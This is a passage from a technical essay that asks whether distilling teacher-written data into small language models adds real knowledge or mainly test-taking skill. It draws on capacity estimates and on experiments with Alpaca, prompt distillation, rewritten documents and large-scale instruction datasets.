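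Alpaca may still contain enough information to change how a model uses its knowledge. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that bringing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example produced a large part of the possible improvement. This would explain how 3.4 million tokens can turn a base model into an assistant and raise a weak model's MMLU score while adding few facts.

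Capacity limits how closely a student can match the knowledge of a much larger teacher. At 2 bits per parameter, a 1B student can store 2 billion bits and a 70B teacher 140 billion. If the teacher has used most of its capacity, no dataset or training method could fit all of its knowledge into the student. But that limit would matter only after the student had learned far more than it could from Alpaca.

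### Whether pretraining has already filled the weights

Pretraining may already have filled the student's capacity, which these comparisons don't account for. If each token carried 1 bit, LLaMA 7B's trillion tokens of pretraining text would contain about 70 times as many bits as the model could store. If the student is full, new facts might have to replace old ones.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested whether a trained model can still store new information. They pretrained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained all its weights on random sequences like those of Morris and colleagues. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as models trained on such sequences from the start. The experiment didn't measure how much of the earlier knowledge survived.

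If new facts replaced old ones bit for bit, Alpaca could displace at most 0.4% of the knowledge in a 7B model that is already at capacity. The damage can be greater in practice, but experiments by Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the cause is interference between similar facts rather than a lack of capacity.

LoRA adds parameters to a model, and these can store new data. Tan and colleagues froze Qwen2.5 0.5B and trained added LoRA matrices with 550,000 parameters, which stored at least 2.2 bits of new random data per parameter. According to Thinking Machines, even the smallest LoRA set-up for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. At the same rate, it could store 6 or 7 million bits, about twice the realistic estimate for Alpaca. Alajrami and colleagues used LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so their students had this added capacity as well as the original weights, but their MMLU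 scores still did not rise.

### From invented facts to exam subjects

An invented birth date is unrelated to any other fact in the data, while the facts in an exam subject are more connected. A student who understands how the pharyngeal arches develop can work out several anatomy answers from one principle, so real knowledge may take fewer bits than a list of separate facts. But a model has to learn the principle and how to apply it, and bits per parameter do not measure how hard that is. The 14 billion bits are therefore a rough guide to storage and do not predict an MMLU score.

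MMLU also mostly tests knowledge found in textbooks and courses, which a pretraining corpus is likely to repeat many times. Model size matters less for such common facts. In Li's test, a tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 7 points on the easiest tier and 30 on the fourth. The 29-point gap between a 1B and a 70B model on Li's full test is therefore weak evidence of how far apart they must be on MMLU.

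If each of the 14,079 test questions depended on a separate 50-bit fact, about as much information as one invented biography, the facts would take up only 0.7 million bits. But a student model that has not seen the questions must store enough knowledge of all 57 subjects to answer them. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate from word counts that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If they are right, a 7B model could hold all of it.

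A 1B model could hold only 2 billion bits of knowledge, so its size may well limit its score on a broad exam. A score near chance does not prove that size is the cause, because heavily pruned models with several billion parameters also score near chance. To find the limit, researchers would have to train a 1B student on a lot of exam material, repeated and reworded enough times, and see where its score stopped rising.

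## Cases in which text written by a teacher did raise knowledge scores

A 7B student can store far more facts than Alpaca's answers contain, so text with the right content should be able to raise its knowledge scores, and in several experiments it has. In Gudibande et al., training on only 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs raised LLaMA 13B's score on Natural Questions by 7 points. The largest experiments used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some of these gains may come from practice with the test. In the larger experiments, the new facts came mostly from documents that another model had rewritten, rather than from that model's own memory.

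### Science questions written by the teacher

Liu and colleagues, whose students gained little on MMLU-Pro from Tulu 3, had more success with ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science test. They had only about 1,100 training questions, so they showed a 70B Llama model ten of these at a time and had it write a new one in the same style. A 70B teacher fine-tuned on the real questions then supplied the answers. This produced 100,000 examples, about twice as many as Alpaca.

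After training on Tulu 3, the students trained on the new questions with the ordinary next-token loss, then on the real questions with GKD, which had made little difference on Tulu 3. The table gives their accuracy on 672 test questions, on which the teacher scored 91.4.

| Student | Real questions, SFT | Real questions, GKD | New questions, then real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26.7 | 38.1 | 70.3 |
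| 3B | 64.3 | 68.7 | 80.5 |
| 8B | 78.0 | 77.1 | 85.7 |

The 1B student's starting score of 26.7 is no better than guessing among four options. The usual correction for guessing would imply that the share of answers it knew rose from 2% to 60%. But the model had probably learned more school science than that in pretraining. In the PyTorch case study, the instruction-tuned version of the same model answered 55% of CommonsenseQA's questions correctly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also raised much smaller models above chance on MMLU by training them on multiple-choice questions from other tests. Much of the 44-point gain therefore probably came from the student learning how to take the test. The 11-point gain from GKD, which used no new questions, is consistent with this.

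The larger students could already answer in this format, so their gains are better evidence of added knowledge. The 8B student gained 7.7 points, or about 52 questions, which is more than sampling error would explain.

Most of the improvement came from the first part of the new data, and scores levelled off well before 100,000 questions. Practice with the format would produce this pattern, since a model can learn a format from a few thousand examples. The pattern could also arise if the 70B model kept writing about the same facts because its prompts always used examples from the same small set.

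The ARC questions covered the tested subject and had the same format as the test. The number of examples cannot be the main difference between them and Alpaca, because Ghita and colleagues trained an unpruned Qwen3-32B on 200,000 financial headlines and it gained nothing on MMLU.

### The same gain without training

An earlier experiment helps us judge how much of such a gain is knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the student. The teacher answered training questions from existing tests, and the student trained on those questions and the teacher's final answers, without explanations.

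The researchers also tested the untrained student with a prompt to reason before answering. QASC contains science questions that require combining several facts, and RiddleSense contains riddles.

| Test | Untrained, plain prompt | Trained, plain prompt | Untrained, reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 52.4 | 81.5 | 85.9 |
| QASC | 57.1 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.4 | 76.7 | 76.6 |
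| RiddleSense | 47.9 | 68.8 | 67.8 |

Training on the teacher's answers added 20 to 29 points to the student's scores. But the untrained student did about as well as the trained one on three of the tests, and better on ARC, when it could reason before answering. It must already have held most of the knowledge it needed, so training mainly taught it to give the answer directly. Letting the teacher reason before choosing its answers made them more accurate but changed the student's scores by less than a point.

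The untrained 8B model's 85.9 on ARC also nearly matches the 85.7 that Liu and colleagues' 8B student reached after 100,000 extra questions. The match may be partly luck, because the two experiments used different versions of the model and possibly different test questions. Still, even the 8B student's gain could have come from better use of knowledge it already had.

### Teaching a model what a document says

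Questions about newly supplied documents test learning more clearly, because the student is less likely to know the answers already. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024) used prompt distillation to teach models the contents of Amazon reviews, Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles and Reddit posts.

Teacher and student start as copies of the same model, but only the teacher has the document in its prompt. The model first writes questions and answers about each document while it can read it. The student then sees only a question $q$ and the answer $a$ so far, and trains to match the probabilities of the teacher, which also sees the document $c$:

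$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, q, a_{<n}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid q, a_{<n})\big).$$

This loss is forward KL, which strongly raises the probability of a fact the student lacks. Suppose a reviewer returned a kettle because its lid leaked, and only the teacher copy of the model sees the review. Most words in an answer about the return are about as predictable without the review, so the teacher and student already agree on them and the loss there is close to zero. They disagree at the word "lid", which the teacher can look up and the student can only guess. Training therefore concentrates on the new fact, whereas SFT would also push the student towards the exact phrasing of the answer.

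For each of the four sources, the researchers used about 200 documents and 30,000 training questions, or roughly 150 questions per document. They tested the students on 1,000 other questions, which a different model had reworded so that they made sense without the document. The students wrote out their own answers, and a judge model marked them. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 3B. In the last column, the untrained model could consult documents that a search system had retrieved.

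| Source | Before training | After SFT | After prompt distillation | Untrained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12.6 | 69.1 | 76.4 | 85.4 |
| Wikipedia | 46.7 | 84.3 | 90.0 | 94.5 |
| New York Times | 18.6 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 91.9 |
| Reddit | 12.1 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 75.3 |

Most of this gain must be new knowledge. The untrained model answered 75–95% of the questions when it had documents to consult, so it could already handle the format. What it lacked was the content. (The scores before training are somewhat less certain than the others, because they depended more on which model did the marking.)

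Averaged over the four sources, ordinary SFT on questions about the documents added 50 points and prompt distillation added 57, so the choice of loss mattered much less than having many questions about the facts in the test. Each of these students had 30,000 questions about 200 documents, whereas Alpaca spreads 52,002 examples over all the subjects its teacher generated.

A stronger teacher often did not help. When a 70B model replaced Llama 3 8B in both writing the answers and supplying the probabilities, the 8B student's scores fell by 1 or 2 points on three of the sources and rose by 2.5 on Reddit. Kujanpää and colleagues suggest that a student with a larger teacher uses some of its training to copy the teacher's style. The larger model's additional knowledge is of little use here because the facts are in the document.

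Qwen2.5 3B was an exception, apparently because it wrote poor training material. When a 14B model wrote the answers instead, Qwen2.5 3B's average was about 6 points higher after SFT and about 2 points higher after prompt distillation.

Learning these facts did not raise scores on a general exam. Llama 3 8B's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro fell from 38.3 to 34.0 after prompt distillation and to 31.9 after SFT. In another run, half of each training batch came from Tulu 3, and the model had to keep its original probabilities on that half. This limited the fall to about a point, and the model learned the documents almost as well. A model's exam score can therefore stay flat or fall even when it has learned many facts that the exam does not test.

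### Several accounts of the same material

Newer work suggests that how a text presents a fact also affects how well a model learns it. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of OLMo 2 models on 36 documents newer than the models' original training data. These were computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports. GPT-5 mini rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.

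The study compared these rewritten versions with repeated originals and with plain paraphrases, using the same number of tokens each time. Some of the multiple-choice test questions covered facts stated in the documents, and others required the model to combine facts. The table shows accuracy for the 7B model in the experiment that most closely followed its original pretraining.

| Text about the documents | Stated facts | Combined facts |
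|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

Compared with repeating the originals, paraphrasing them added almost nothing, while the rewritten versions added about 5 points on questions about stated facts and 9 on questions about combined facts. The 9-point figure is less precise because it comes from only 322 questions. The test phrases occurred less often in the rewritten versions than in the originals, so the gain did not come from more exposure to the answers.

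However, when completing statements, the model trained only on rewritten versions assigned a lower probability to the exact words of the original documents than the model trained on the originals did. The model trained on a mixture of originals, paraphrases and rewritten versions assigned them the highest probability, so a student that has to reproduce specific wording probably needs both original and rewritten text.

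The 1B student gained little from the rewritten versions, but an advantage appeared at 7B and increased with model size up to 32B. Better presentation may therefore not help the smallest students much, even when the text covers the right facts.

The ability of the model that wrote the text hardly affected the student's score. Lee and colleagues generated the versions with eleven different model configurations, and the student's best accuracy on stated facts was always between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The open model gpt-oss-20B had the least knowledge of the subjects before it was given the documents, yet its versions worked best. The amount of text a model wrote predicted the student's score better ($r = 0.68$) than the model's size or knowledge did. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method works as a way to enlarge the data and does not need a strong teacher.

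It also takes a lot of text. In the main experiments, the students were trained on about 41 million tokens about the 36 documents, more than a million per document. The total is about 12 times the length of all Alpaca's answers.

### Instructions at the scale of pretraining

A dataset of instructions and answers can carry as much information as ordinary text if it is large enough and draws on enough sources, so Alpaca's format is not what prevents the student from learning facts. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned whole pretraining corpora into such a dataset in *FineInstructions* and trained models on it from scratch.

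A small model turned about 18 million real requests into templates by replacing the specific parts with blanks. A search system then matched each web document with templates for questions that the document could be used to answer, and another small model filled in the blanks and took the answer from the document. For example, one template was a question about the effects of a medical or psychological condition. When it was matched with a forum post about dental care, the model filled in diabetes, and the answer mentioned gum disease and dry mouth. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. A judge model then removed the poorer examples.

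The larger corpus produced more than a billion examples. The researchers' automatic classification put about 37% of the instructions in science and 10% in medicine, so the dataset contains far more exam-related material than Alpaca. It has 300 billion tokens, about 90,000 times as many as Alpaca's answers.

Patel and colleagues trained 1.8B models on either the original documents or the instructions made from them, with the same number of tokens. They did this with two corpora, training on one of 23 billion tokens four times and on one of 300 billion once. The models wrote out their answers, and GPT-5 mini marked them. Only some of the questions from each test were used, so the scores are not comparable with ordinary MMLU results.

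| Test (number of questions) | 23B, documents | 23B, instructions | 300B, documents | 300B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (681) | 30.1 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (185) | 15.1 | 33.5 | 15.7 | 25.9 |
| ARC (91) | 29.7 | 50.5 | 20.9 | 49.5 |
| TriviaQA (1,328) | 3.2 | 13.2 | 20.4 | 20.9 |

Training on instructions raised MMLU by 17 points with either corpus, but with the larger one, the TriviaQA score was almost unchanged. If the instructions had taught the model many more facts, it should have answered more of the TriviaQA questions too. The model trained on documents could answer a fifth of those questions, yet it scored barely above chance on MMLU. The MMLU gain at this scale therefore looks mostly like the model getting better at answering multiple-choice questions.

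The result with the smaller corpus is stronger evidence of a gain in knowledge, because TriviaQA rose by 10 points. The instructions may have helped the model learn facts from limited text, perhaps because they leave out page headers and other low-value material. But the model trained on documents scored only 3.2, so it may also have had trouble answering questions at all.

Another dataset made from the larger corpus adds question-and-answer pairs to the documents instead of replacing them. A model trained on it scored 23.0 on TriviaQA, the best result at this scale, but only 33.5 on MMLU. So the method that raises MMLU scores most may not be the one that teaches the most facts.

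Results at other sizes also suggest that the capacity to store facts played a limited part in the gain. On the full collection of tests, a 300M model trained on instructions scored 31.9, almost as much as the 1.8B model's 33.0. When trained on documents, the two sizes scored 18.5 and 24.0. If the score depended mainly on how many facts the model could hold, a sixfold increase in parameters should have made more difference. Size did matter above 1.8B, since a 7B model trained on instructions scored 42.6.

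### Teacher probabilities during pretraining

A student can also learn from a teacher's full probabilities throughout pretraining. The training text is then a general corpus, which covers many more subjects than a set of everyday requests.

Busbridge and colleagues wanted to predict when this works better than ordinary pretraining, and fitted this law to their students' results:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

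Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses in predicting text. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary pretraining on $D_S$ tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, which brings its loss closer to the teacher's. The middle factor accounts for the capacity gap. The law predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

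According to this law, distillation is more efficient than ordinary pretraining only if the student's budget of text or computation is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If the teacher would be trained just to make one student, it is better to spend that computation on the student directly.

This does not show how much exam knowledge distillation adds. A student that predicts general text better has probably learned more facts, but most of the models in the study scored too close to chance on MMLU to test that. Busbridge and colleagues cite the Gemma, Minitron and AFM model families as cases where distillation during pretraining gave better results than ordinary training. They also cite a study that found the opposite, but they give no MMLU scores for any of these cases. The Minitron models regained most of their MMLU scores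 on about 100 billion tokens, but they started from pruned weights, so their scores do not show how much knowledge distillation added. To measure the effect on MMLU, researchers would have to train two small models from scratch on the same text, only one of them with a teacher, for long enough that both score well above chance.

### Open models trained on the answers of closed ones

Developers of open models commonly train them on the outputs of closed models, whose weights are not public. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this practice and stresses choosing good prompts and filtering the teacher's answers. A higher score after such training does not show whether the student gained knowledge or a skill such as reasoning or coding. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare the same model trained with and without the closed model's outputs.
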